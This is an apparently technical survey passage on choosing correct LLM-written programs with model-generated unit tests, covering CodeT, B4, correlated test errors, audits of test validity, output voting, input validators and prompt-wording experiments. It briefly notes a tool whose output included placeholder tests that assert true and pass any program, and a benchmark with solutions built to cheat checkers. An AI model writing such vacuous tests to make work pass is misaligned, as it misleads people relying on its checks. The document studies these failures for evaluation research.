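Choosing the program that passes the most tests selects P3, which passes four. CodeT instead scores each group of programs by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. The group of P1 and P2 scores 2 × 3 = 6, P3 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and P4 scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT picks a correct program.

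Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that wrong programs fail in different ways and that the language model samples programs and tests independently and at random. The idea of counting agreement comes from RANSAC, an algorithm that fits a model to noisy data by looking for the largest set of points that agree.

Chen, Hong and colleagues worked out when each method should succeed. They make three assumptions:

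- Correct programs for a problem all pass the same tests, and those are the valid tests.
- Whether each program is correct and whether each test is valid are independent random events.
- A wrong program's result on a test depends only on whether the test is valid, and is otherwise independent of every other result.

Under these assumptions, counting passes becomes almost certain to find a correct program as the number of valid tests grows. If the tests stay fixed and the number of wrong programs grows, its accuracy falls towards zero, for the same reason as in the example of the 50 lucky candidates. CodeT can improve with more programs, but only if the share of programs that are correct, times the number of valid tests, exceeds the share that are in a wrong group, times the number of tests that group passes. Otherwise, generating more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose the wrong group.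 These results apply to very large numbers of tests or programs, and the CodeT proof covers only one wrong group at a time.

The paper's selection method, also called B4, picks the group most likely to be correct given the whole table of passes and failures. It needs prior guesses about four rates: how often programs are correct, how often tests are valid, how often wrong programs pass valid tests, and how often they pass invalid ones. Data from several models on HumanEval suggested that wrong programs seldom pass invalid tests, since a program would have to make the particular mistake that the test expects. B4 therefore treats a group as less likely to be correct if accepting it would mean that many wrong programs had passed invalid tests.

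For CodeGen, an open model from 2022, their measurements suggested that typically 30% of the tests were valid, and that wrong programs passed 40% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. A wrong program then passes 19% of all tests (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), while a correct one passes 30%. Requiring a program to pass four out of four tests would keep fewer than 1% of the correct programs, but ranking programs by how many tests they pass could still use the difference between the two rates. Current models write far better tests, but the same contrast between requiring every pass and ranking should appear on problems that are hard for them.

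As a shortcut, B4 treats all programs in a group as correct or wrong together. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) checked whether calculating each program's probability exactly would change the choice. At B4's default settings, the choice stayed the same in all 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 saved sets of results. Cai also found 156 sets in which programs that passed the available benchmark tests disagreed on the generated ones. If those programs are correct, they break the assumption that correct programs always agree, but some may be wrong because the benchmark tests were incomplete.

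### When the errors are not independent

Independence is the weakest assumption in all these calculations. A test writer often produces a whole suite in one reply, so one misreading can make every test invalid. Suppose 85% of suites are entirely valid and 15% entirely invalid. Each test is still valid with probability 0.85, but requiring programs to pass every test now keeps 85% of the correct ones, whether there are four tests or forty. The a^k formula exaggerates the loss of correct programs when invalid tests cluster. But clustering also prevents ranking from averaging out the errors, because an entirely invalid suite has no valid tests to offset the invalid ones.

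Clustering also affects wrong programs. Those that pass several tests are disproportionately ones that this kind of test can't detect, so each new test removes fewer. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the effect for repeated checks that always accept correct answers and accept 30% of wrong ones. The calculation assumes that half the answers are correct to begin with and that two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

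| Checks passed | Wrong share if checks are independent | Wrong share with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If some wrong programs pass every test that the test writer would ever produce, more tests can't raise the correct share of accepted programs above a fixed limit. When half the candidates are correct and 30% of the wrong ones pass every such test, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. Han also shows that extra checks can eventually lower the correct share when nearly every correct answer has some chance of failing each check, while a few wrong answers almost always pass.

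A formula for voting judges gives a rough idea of how little extra tests add when their errors are correlated. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), k votes whose errors have an average correlation φ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the errors of nine language models judging the same items had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If the errors of unit tests had an average correlation of 0.3, four tests would be worth 2.1 independent tests, and a hundred would be worth only 3.3.

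The worst case is a misreading that the test writer shares with the code writer. If both overlook the word "distinct" in the running example, the code writer produces `sorted(xs)[-2]` and the test writer expects 5 for [5,5,3]. Each further test with a repeated maximum is then one more that the wrong program passes and the correct one fails. CodeT may fail as well, because programs with the same misreading form a large group. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this with common-mode failure in engineering, where supposedly separate components fail together from a shared cause. A separate test-writing agent helps only if it doesn't adopt the first agent's interpretation, which can happen if it reads the first agent's code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after faulty code detect fewer faults. The same model may also misread the problem in the same way without seeing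 the code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in CodeT. With one of the weaker Codex models, a correct program was among the candidates but did not make it into the top group for 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. They attributed about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases or missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

Menet and colleagues argue that running more tests can't settle what an ambiguous problem description means. They had a Qwen3 model revise its code over ten rounds, using results from either the benchmark's tests or tests the model wrote. With its own tests, the model scored 31 percentage points lower on BigCodeBenchHard and 16 lower on a set of quantum-programming problems, but it did equally well on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include worked examples. Bad test writing may explain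 part of those gaps. Still, when they added a description of the benchmark's tests, with examples, to the quantum problems, the model's improvement over the ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

Cai proves that in some cases no method can reliably tell from test results alone which tests are valid and which programs are correct. Suppose 97% of programs pass both of two tests, 1% pass neither, and 1% pass each test alone. This pattern can arise if both tests are valid and 96% of the programs are correct. It can also arise if both tests are invalid, only about 1% of the programs are correct, and the incorrect programs pass each test 99% of the time because they share its mistake. Generating more programs doesn't help, because the expected results are the same in both situations. Any method that usually chooses correctly in one situation must usually choose wrongly in the other, unless it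 has information beyond the results, such as one test known to be valid.

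## Audits of expected outputs and input difficulty

The probability calculations depend on how often a model-written test is valid, which can only be found by measurement. Researchers have measured it by asking programmers to review tests and by running tests on programs they already trust.

### What human reviewers found in the minimal suites

Gureja and colleagues took 300 Python programs from their data pipeline, 200 that had passed the minimal suites and 100 that had failed them. Junior programmers read each suite alongside the problem description and labelled it for correctness and completeness. They then wrote further tests for edge cases and error handling, without seeing the program. Two senior programmers reviewed the juniors' tests and corrected or extended them. The researchers then ran each program on the model's tests, the juniors' tests and the seniors' tests.

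The reviewers judged 21% of the model's tests correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. In the running example, a suite that checks only [3,1,2] and [-4,-1,-9] would be correct but incomplete, because neither list has a repeated maximum. The percentages exclude 27 samples that the reviewers marked "unsure". They seem to describe whole suites, since each sample got one label.

About a quarter of the suites therefore contained a mistake. If a suite has three tests with independent errors, about 91% of the tests are valid, because 0.91³ is roughly 0.75. Even with that many valid tests, setting τ = 1 would reject every correct program on a quarter of the problems. However, the researchers chose the two-to-one mix of accepted and rejected programs, so the rate in the whole pipeline could be different.

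To compare the verdicts of two sets of tests, Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, written κ. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one accepts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. Suppose two test suites each accept 8 of 10 programs and give the same verdict on 8 of the 10. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of programs, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. κ is low despite the 80% agreement rate because both suites accept most programs and would therefore often agree by chance.

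Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely above chance (κ = 0.07), compared with κ = 0.77 between the juniors' and the seniors' tests. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the seniors started from the juniors' tests instead of writing their own. But the juniors had also read the model's tests before writing theirs, which, if it had any effect, should have raised the first figure.

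### Whether the filter removes wrong code

Gureja and colleagues put the share of correct tests at 76.3% (slightly more than the sum of their two categories) and infer that the filter effectively removes wrong programs. Yet 49 of the 100 rejected programs passed the juniors' tests. The inference could still be true, since a filter might remove every wrong program along with many correct ones. Checking it requires knowing how many of the 200 accepted programs are wrong. This can't be determined from the share of correct suites, because a correct but incomplete suite lets wrong programs through.

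The reported κ allows a rough estimate. If the 49% and the κ of 0.07 refer to the same expert tests and to all 300 programs, the counts must be close to these:

| Verdict of the model's tests | Pass the experts' tests | Fail the experts' tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 113 | 87 | 200 |
| Rejected | 49 | 51 | 100 |

In this reconstruction, 51% of the rejected programs fail the experts' tests, compared with about 43% of the accepted ones. The filter catches 51 of the 138 failing programs, or 37%, while rejecting a third of all programs at random would catch 33%. The counts would change if the seniors' tests gave different results on the rejected programs than the juniors' tests did, but with a κ of 0.07, the gap between the two failure rates would stay at about 7 or 8 points. The claim that the filter effectively removes wrong code therefore looks mistaken, at least for minimal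 suites. However, the experts aimed their tests at error handling, so some programs may have failed for not meeting requirements that the problem never stated.

Invalid tests explain only part of the disagreement. On the samples whose tests the reviewers had verified as correct, κ was still only 0.09. Based on the reconstructed counts, it should have risen to roughly 0.4, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong and thorough expert tests should reject it too. Perhaps the experts' tests missed some faults, or some suites looked right to a reader but didn't run, for example because of a missing import or a wrong function name. Shi and colleagues found that such failures were common in an audit of 14,320 model-written Java tests, where 19.7% failed to execute successfully.

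The experts did not review structured or contrastive suites, which are probably more complete but also contain the error-handling tests that are easiest to get wrong.

### How often tests are invalid, and why

The figures are much worse for harder problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* cites an earlier study in which often 34–62% of model-written tests were invalid, and reports similar rates. In its experiments, three models wrote tests from the problem descriptions in two sets of difficult Python problems, and a test counted as valid if the reference solution passed it. When the models wrote each test in a single step, 35–70% of the tests were valid.

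They also drew a random sample of 100 invalid tests and had two graduate students classify the causes. The students agreed on 79% of the cases, and a third student settled the rest.

| Cause of the invalid test | Share |
|---|---|
| Expects behaviour that the specification doesn't request | 28% |
| Calls a function or library wrongly | 19% |
| Misunderstands the function's logic | 15% |
| Misreads the logic of an edge case | 12% |
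| The problem description is ambiguous or incomplete | 12% |
| The input breaks a stated constraint | 7% |
| Wrong output format | 7% |

Misunderstood logic and misread edge cases together account for 27% of the sample. Invented requirements and unclear descriptions, which better arithmetic would not fix, account for 40%. Requests for error handling probably add to the largest category.

Small models do even worse on programming-contest problems. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, asked two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters for up to three tests per problem. They ran the test inputs on several programs that the contest's judges had accepted. Where all the programs agreed on the output, the model's expected output matched it only 28–59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems. Only 2.5–11.5%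 of suites had every expected output confirmed by the accepted programs. With suites like these, a filter at τ = 1 would reject nearly every correct program.

By contrast, at most about 3% of the tests in the Java audit by Shi and colleagues had wrong expected outputs. The test writer could see the function being tested, and that same function decided whether the test passed. A test that copied a bug from the code would count as correct, so this low rate is weak evidence about tests for code that may be wrong.

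### Harder inputs and their expected outputs

Models tend to test the normal case unless directed otherwise, and the minimal prompt addresses this by requiring at least two non-trivial inputs. Among the Java tests that ran, Shi and colleagues found that models supplied a null value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Average coverage was much higher for true/false arguments, at above 93%. The same gaps appeared in tests of simple functions, so complicated code isn't the only cause.

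Asking a model for a test that exposes a bug can make its expected outputs worse. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* measured this on 170 Python problems, each with a faulty program that already passed 50–95% of the benchmark's tests. The bugs are subtle, so ordinary inputs usually don't trigger them. One prompt gave the model the problem description and asked for a valid test. The other added the faulty program and asked for a test that the program would fail. The table lists the result for the plain request first, then the result for the request to break the program.

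| Model | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.0% → 38.0% | 46.9% → 37.1% | 10.2% → 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% → 40.6% | 39.8% → 26.9% | 9.0% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% → 39.8% | 57.3% → 40.8% | 13.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.3% → 52.0% | 47.3% → 48.4% | 11.4% → 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% → 54.5% | 57.3% → 60.4% | 17.3% → 33.3% |
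| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% → 54.3% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 17.8% → 33.3% |

For the three small models, the gain in revealing inputs and the loss in correct expected outputs nearly cancel out. The larger models find about twice as many revealing inputs with little or no loss in output accuracy, so their share of useful tests roughly doubles or more. The trade-off is mostly a weakness of small models, and even the larger ones, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are old by now. Still, each of the larger models got more than a third of the expected outputs wrong with either prompt.

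The two prompts differ in more than difficulty, because only one of them shows the faulty program. A small model might copy that program's wrong answer into the test. Copying doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5 7B, because its accuracy also fell, from 59% to 43%, on inputs that did not expose the bug. The faulty program's answer is right on those inputs, so copying would have helped, and the inputs had probably become harder to work out.

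The value of harder inputs also depends on how subtle the bugs are. In the same study, models repaired faulty programs over three rounds, using the generated tests as feedback. When people had planted fairly obvious bugs, Qwen2.5 7B ended with 79.8% of programs correct using ordinary tests and 75.3% using tests meant to break the code. On subtle bugs, it ended with 17.1% correct using ordinary tests and 24.1% using the harder ones. Each of the three small models gained from the harder tests only on the subtle bugs.

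#### Finding a revealing input at all

A model can fail to find an input that exposes a bug even when it doesn't have to work out the expected output. REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark by Sinha and colleagues, gives a model an incorrect solution to a programming-contest problem and asks for a permitted input on which the solution fails. A correct program supplies the expected output. According to the summary in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models found such an input less than 9% of the time, though they could solve about 48% of the problems themselves.

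Later models do far better on a similar task. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's tests and asked models to find inputs that made them fail. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs, GPT-5-Mini 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.7%. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 23.8%. These scores are not directly comparable with REFUTE's, because the programs were different, but they show that the 9% no longer describes what models can do and that reasoning before writing a test greatly improves the choice of input.

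#### The missing experiment

No known study varies only the share of non-trivial inputs. Such a study would ask for none, one, two or more non-trivial inputs while keeping the rest of the prompt, the number of tests and the visible code fixed, and would count both the wrong programs caught and the correct programs rejected. Gureja and colleagues compared prompts with different quotas of non-trivial inputs, but the prompts also differed in the number of tests they asked for and the code they showed. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* also changed the visible code along with the request. The minimal prompt's figure of two in three is therefore a guess.

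The missing study would also need to define input difficulty, because an input can be unusual without being hard to work out. The list [5,5,3] catches the bug in `sorted(xs)[-2]`, and the correct answer, 3, is easy to see. A list of 40 random numbers takes longer to check and will usually miss the bug. Small inputs with an unusual feature therefore seem better for a test writer that has to predict outputs itself. CodeHacker applies a similar rule when a model must state a correct output by itself. The input has to be a very small boundary case, the model must explain each step, and a second model checks the result.

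### Voting on the expected output

One way to get more valid tests is to ask the model for the same expected output several times and take the most common answer. This works if the model's correct answers agree and its mistakes vary. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* samples eight answers for each input and discards the test unless more than half of them agree.

Voting mattered most for hard inputs. UTGen is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on error-exposing inputs paired with outputs from correct programs. When the model used the tests to repair code, 37.5% of programs were correct with UTGen's tests, against 34.8% with ordinary tests. Without voting, the figures fell to 26.2% and 30.8%. UTGen's harder tests then did worse than the ordinary ones because too many of their expected outputs were wrong.

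*Consistency Meets Verification* builds a longer procedure, ConVerTest, around the same idea:

1. The model writes only the scenario and the input of each test, leaving the expected output blank.
2. It fills in each blank several times, and the most common version wins.
3. It writes several candidate programs, questioning and revising each one.
4. The procedure groups programs that pass the same tests, much as CodeT does, and picks a program from the best group.
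5. It keeps the tests that this program passes and discards the others.

The table shows the share of valid tests at each stage. "One step" means the model wrote the input and the expected output together.

| Problems and model | One step | Input first | With voting | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 70% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-Mini | 61% | 68% | 72% | 86% |
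| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma 3.3 | 35% | 45% | 51% | 90% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-Mini | 70% | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| LBPP, Gemma 3.3 | 38% | 45% | 53% | 84% |

Choosing the input first requires only a different prompt and adds 4–10 points. It also raised line coverage and mutation scores. Voting adds another 3–13 points, and filtering adds 7–39.

The filter discarded only 4% to 11% of the valid tests, but each of them had found a bug in the chosen program, because the filter discards a test only when that program fails it. Mutation scores fell by at most 2 points after filtering, but they are based on artificial faults and can't reveal this loss. The filter suits a test suite meant to protect a finished program from later changes, but it is riskier when the tests are used to check programs written by the same model.

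### Computing the output by running code

When a trusted program exists, it can compute the expected output. In CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues have the model write only inputs, and a verified solution produces the outputs. This removes the trade-off between difficulty and correctness, since the program handles strange inputs as reliably as ordinary ones, provided that they are allowed.

That condition often fails. Liang and colleagues tested the common shortcut of running each input on one accepted program and recording its output as the correct answer. They generated more inputs by mechanically altering those in a model's own tests, then kept the tests that caught the most wrong programs. The altered inputs seemed to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. When the researchers ran the same inputs on the other accepted programs and dropped every test on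 which those programs disagreed or crashed, the gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points.

Most of the dropped inputs broke the problem's rules. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of them without knowing how the programs had behaved. From these reviews, the study used weighting to estimate that both students would judge 94.4% of dropped inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. So agreement among several correct programs is a good check on an input, though it occasionally discards a valid one.

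A test with a forbidden input can appear to catch a bug in a correct program. Suppose the input in the running example is guaranteed to be a list of numbers, but a test supplies the string "hello". A reference solution that removes duplicates and sorts returns "l", which becomes the expected output. Another correct program might track the two largest values, starting from minus infinity, and crash when it compares a letter with a number.

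CodeHacker guards against this with a validator, a small program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints. A model writes the validator, then tests it with forbidden inputs it should reject and unusual but permitted ones it should accept. Shi and colleagues ran their refined validators on existing collections of contest tests and found that only 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection, satisfied the constraints. Experts who examined 600 of CodeHacker's own tests found no violations. Fewer than 5% of the cases needed a person to repair the validator or the program that judges answers.

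#### Writing a program that writes the input

Large inputs raise a further problem, since a model can't reliably type out a list of 100,000 numbers. It can write a short program that produces one, called an input generator, and CodeHacker's models do this in C++. A generator normally still needs a trusted program for the output. Sometimes, though, the test writer can build the input around an answer that it already knows:

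```python
xs = [99_999] * 50 + [99_998]
xs += [random.randrange(99_998) for _ in range(99_949)]
random.shuffle(xs)
```

This list has 100,000 values in random order. It contains 50 copies of 99,999, one 99,998, and random values below 99,998, so the second-largest distinct value is always 99,998. The faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` returns 99,999 and fails. None of the three test-writing prompts refers to generators, although the contrastive prompt includes a request for large inputs.

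New problems usually have no trusted program for computing the expected outputs. A model can write a program to compute them, which removes calculation errors. However, if that program and the candidate solutions are based on the same misreading of the problem, the tests will not reveal it.

### Checkers that reject every answer

Current models still write checks that reject correct solutions. In *VerifierBench*, an agent receives a task's instructions and environment and writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject the rest. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden solutions, including valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to cheat. Under the same set-up, checkers written by 19 models rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. The best overall, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%.

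The high rejection rates are partly an artifact, because a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score on invalid solutions. In four further runs with GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything, and they caused 93–96% of all false rejections. The remaining two thirds rarely rejected a valid solution. These errors are clustered like those in the probability calculations, where a suite is either entirely usable or entirely useless, and they make an average validity rate misleading.

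One checker for a bank's customer-service task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The agent's own trial solution had not used that query, and the trial never passed because the agent had used up its allowance for running code. Telling GPT-6-astra to reason harder barely changed its overall score (+0.5 points in one set-up and −1.3 in another), but it made the model run out of that allowance in 77 of 127 tasks in the first set-up, up from 4.

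Running one correct solution through the checker before using it would reveal most of these failures. A pipeline without a reference solution can approximate this by flagging any suite that no candidate passes. On a hard problem, every candidate may be wrong, so trying a second set of tests is better than discarding the problem. A checker that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. *VerifierBench* suggests varying whatever the task leaves unspecified and checking that the verdict stays the same, but does not measure how much this helps.

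## Experiments that vary the prompt's wording, length and format

Researchers can tell whether one prompt produces better tests than another by trying both on the same models and the same code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 test suites by combining four prompts with ten model configurations and 100 Python classes. A class bundles data with functions that work on it, so testing one usually means creating an object and calling several functions in turn. The ten configurations were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning.

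All four prompts included the finished class, which the researchers assumed was correct. This makes the task easier than checking candidate code against a problem description, because the model can work out the expected output from the class's code.

### Four prompts of 18 to 77 lines

The researchers wrote the longest prompt themselves and adapted the other three from earlier work. The shortest, at 18 lines, comes from *Large-scale, Independent and Comprehensive study of the power of LLMs* (Ouedraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024). This prompt asks a "professional software tester" to test all the methods (functions) in the class. A 29-line prompt comes from *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (Chudic and Çalıklı, 2026). A 30-line prompt from the TestEval benchmark asks for full coverage.

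The 77-line prompt has two parts that the others lack. One is an analysis phase, in which the model lists the following before it writes any tests:

- the paths through the code;
- the methods;
- the valid ranges of the inputs used to create an object;
- outside dependencies to replace with stand-ins;
- the situations that raise errors;
- the ways the object's data can change.

The other part asks for tests that fail if anyone changes an operator, a constant, a condition or a return value. A correct solution to the running example shows what this involves:

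```python
def second_largest(xs):
    v = sorted(set(xs))
    return v[-2] if len(v) > 1 else None
```

Possible changes include turning `-2` into `-1`, `>` into `>=`, or `1` into `2`. Tests on [3,1,2], [7] and [2,1] with the right expected outputs detect all three changes. But the tests still pass if the programmer forgets `set`, so the instruction shares the weakness of mutation scores described earlier.

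The instruction in the longest prompt also nearly describes how the researchers scored the tests. They used Cosmic Ray, a mutation tool that makes small changes to operators, constants and conditions. Some of the prompt's advantage may come from this match and not carry over to real bugs.

The prompts also differ in the information they contain. Al-Ahmad and colleagues state that every prompt received the same information about the code, but the printed 18-line prompt has no place for the known edge cases that the other three include. The 29-line prompt mentions examples of similar tests but includes none.

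### Small differences in mutation score

Line coverage hardly distinguished the prompts, because its median was 100% for every combination of prompt and configuration. The longest prompt had the highest mutation score in seven of the ten configurations, the shortest in two and the 29-line prompt in one. Within a configuration, the best and worst prompts were usually less than four points apart. The main exception was Claude Opus without extra reasoning, which scored 94.3% with the longest prompt and 84.3% with the 29-line one. Coverage did reflect this one clear failure, since the same combination had the lowest average line coverage in the study, 89.3%.

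Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared the influence of models and prompts using η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in a score associated with one factor. It was 0.0216 for the model configuration and 0.0056 for the prompt, a ratio of 3.9. The interaction between the two was also significant (η² = 0.0238), meaning that a prompt's effect depended on which model received it.

The researchers conclude that people should choose the model before tuning the prompt. That seems sensible, but the ratio compares two small numbers. Model, prompt and their interaction together account for only about 5% of the variation, and much of the rest presumably comes from differences between the classes. The ratio also depends on which prompts were compared. All four showed the code and none specified how many tests to write, so the result provides little evidence about the larger differences between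 the minimal, structured and contrastive prompts.

After correction for multiple comparisons, only 81 of 703 pairs of prompt and configuration differed significantly, and 75 of those involved a Claude model. For the other models, there is little evidence that the choice among these four prompts affected the mutation score.

Larger suites did not score higher. With the longest prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote about 14 to 16 test functions per class and Claude Opus without extra reasoning wrote 56, yet their scores were within about four points of each other. Across all suites, the number of test functions had a correlation of −0.31 with the mutation score. Complicated classes probably get more tests and are also harder to test well, so this correlation doesn't show that extra tests do harm. The 52 classes where Claude Opus's suites ran both with and without extra reasoning allow a fairer comparison.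 Reasoning cut the average suite from 56 test functions to 32, and the mutation score fell by only 1.16 points.

### When suites fail to run

Only about half of the 4,000 suites produced a mutation score. Al-Ahmad and colleagues counted a suite as executable if Cosmic Ray finished running on it, though such a suite can still contain invalid tests. Suites that weren't executable typically crashed while loading, couldn't import something or ran out of time.

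The shortest prompt had the highest share of suites that ran, 57.1%, and the longest had the lowest, 48.8%. The main analysis left out the suites that failed to run, which can make a prompt look better than it is. Suppose two prompts produce equally good tests, scoring 95% on each of five easy classes and 85% on each of five hard ones. If the first prompt's suites crash on all the hard classes, its average is 95%. The second prompt's suites run on all ten classes and average 90%, so the less reliable prompt appears better.

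The next table shows how much the treatment of failed suites matters. Its last two columns are averages over all ten configurations, calculated from the published results for each.

| Prompt | Suites that ran | Mutation score of suites that ran | Score if failed suites count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 lines | 57.1% | 91.8% | 52.4% |
| 29 lines | 51.9% | 91.1% | 47.3% |
| 30 lines | 52.1% | 91.6% | 47.7% |
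| 77 lines | 48.8% | 93.2% | 45.5% |

Counting failures as zero moves the longest prompt from first place to last. The scores for suites that run matter most if the pipeline requests a new suite after each crash, since crashes are easy to detect. But a pipeline that treats a crash as a failed test will reject every candidate for that problem, including the correct ones, so the scores that count failures as zero matter more there.

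The same distortion affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek's standard version averaged 94.8% with the longest prompt, but that average covers only 11 of the 100 classes. Human-written suites scored 88.3% on 82 classes, so Al-Ahmad and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the models write better tests than people.

It is not clear why the longest prompt more often produced suites that failed to run. The gap comes entirely from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek configurations, where 40% of the longest prompt's suites ran, compared with 56% of the shortest prompt's. With Claude, the longest prompt did slightly better, at 62% against 59%. Perhaps the extra demands for stand-ins, shared set-up code and grouped tests gave some models more chances to make mistakes.

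### Import, format and library clauses

Most of the Claude failures had a much simpler cause, a mistake in the prompt. Each of the four prompts specified the line that imports the class, and a program filled in the class's name, sometimes with the wrong capitalization. Python names are case-sensitive, so when Claude copied the line exactly, the import failed and none of the tests could run. The same thing would happen in the running example if the prompt had an instruction to import `Second_Largest` from a file that defines `second_largest`. Claude's executable shares, between 46% and 69% depending on the configuration, therefore probably understate how well it writes tests.

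Leaving out the import line can be even worse. The prompt printed in Chudic and Çalıklı's paper gives the model the code and some example tests, but doesn't say how to import the code. They used GPT-4o on HumanEval and ClassEval, with example tests from human programmers, GPT-4o itself and Pynguin, a conventional test generator. The table shows how many of the new tests passed on the benchmark's own solutions, before and after a program applied nine simple repair rules.

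| Source of examples | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after | ClassEval, before | ClassEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 0.6% | 81.2% | 20.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 76.5% | 18.7% | 84.3% |
| Pynguin | 6.1% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 82.2% |

Most of the repairs consisted of adding the missing import. That single line, which a program can write, made far more difference than any of the prompt wordings that Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared. It is probably safest for the pipeline to add the import itself, using a name it has checked against the code, instead of asking the model to write it.

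After the repairs, 16–24% of the tests still failed. Since the benchmark solutions are supposed to be correct, these tests were presumably invalid or still broken, and adding imports would not fix them.

Models may also fail to follow instructions about format. Ouedraogo and colleagues asked models ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 to put marker lines before and after the test code so that a program could extract it. The models did this inconsistently, and the researchers could find no code in about 12% of the 216,300 replies. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

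The basic Java prompt in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) ends by asking the model to return only the code, but about 4% of the resulting files contained additional classes or interfaces. Some of these were harmless helpers or empty placeholders, but others replaced parts of the program under test, so the tests no longer checked the original. For the same reason, one of Chudic and Çalıklı's repair rules removes a copy of the tested function from the test file. A clause that permits only imports and the test class, as in the minimal prompt, should work better than a request for code only, but neither study tested that wording.

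None of these studies compares testing libraries. Al-Ahmad and colleagues used pytest, a popular Python library, in all four prompts, and so did Chudic and Çalıklı. The Java studies used versions of JUnit. Whether the choice of library, such as pytest or *unittest*, affects the quality of the tests therefore remains open.

### Asking the model to reason or plan first

Ouedraogo and colleagues compared five ways of prompting for tests of 690 Java classes:

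- *zero-shot*, a plain request without examples;
- *few-shot*, which adds an example class together with its tests;
- *chain-of-thought*, which asks the model to reason step by step;
- *tree-of-thought*, which asks it to explore several lines of reasoning;
- *guided tree-of-thought*, which has the model play three testers who improve each other's work.

On the two larger sets of classes, GPT-3.5 wrote 1.6 and 2.3 times as many compilable test suites with the guided prompt as with the plain request. But across all models and prompts, only 12% of the suites with correct Java syntax compiled. The most common error by far was a reference to something that didn't exist.

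The coverage results are harder to interpret. Among the GPT-3.5 suites that compiled, median line coverage was 75% with chain-of-thought, 42% with the guided version, 28% with the plain request and 16% with an example. Each median describes a different set of suites, so the comparison has the same weakness as the mutation scores above. For Mistral 7B the order changed completely, and chain-of-thought had the lowest median, about 1%. Higher coverage was of little use here. The mutation score was 0% because most of the passing tests exercised interfaces, abstract classes or trivial methods with no real logic to break.

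Planning still helps with newer models, at least in some respects. Shi and colleagues compared four ways of generating Java tests. The first was a plain request. The second had the model plan the behaviour, inputs, branches and error conditions to test, and then write the tests from its plan. The third gave the model one round of feedback on the mutants its tests had missed. The fourth was Panta, a tool that repeatedly runs and repairs tests.

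| Approach | Tests that failed or were unusable |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 32.7% |
| Plan first | 21.5% |
| Plan, then mutation feedback | 26.6% |
| Panta | 30.7% |

Planning reduced failures by about a third, but the feedback round reversed part of that reduction. Failures varied more between models, from 13.4% for GPT-5.4 to 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which fits Al-Ahmad and colleagues' finding that the model matters more than the prompt.

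Nearly all of Panta's failures were placeholder tests that only assert that true is true. These placeholders made up 30% of its output. Shi and colleagues had to remove them separately because a placeholder can compile, run and pass. In a pipeline that checks generated code, every program would pass such a test.

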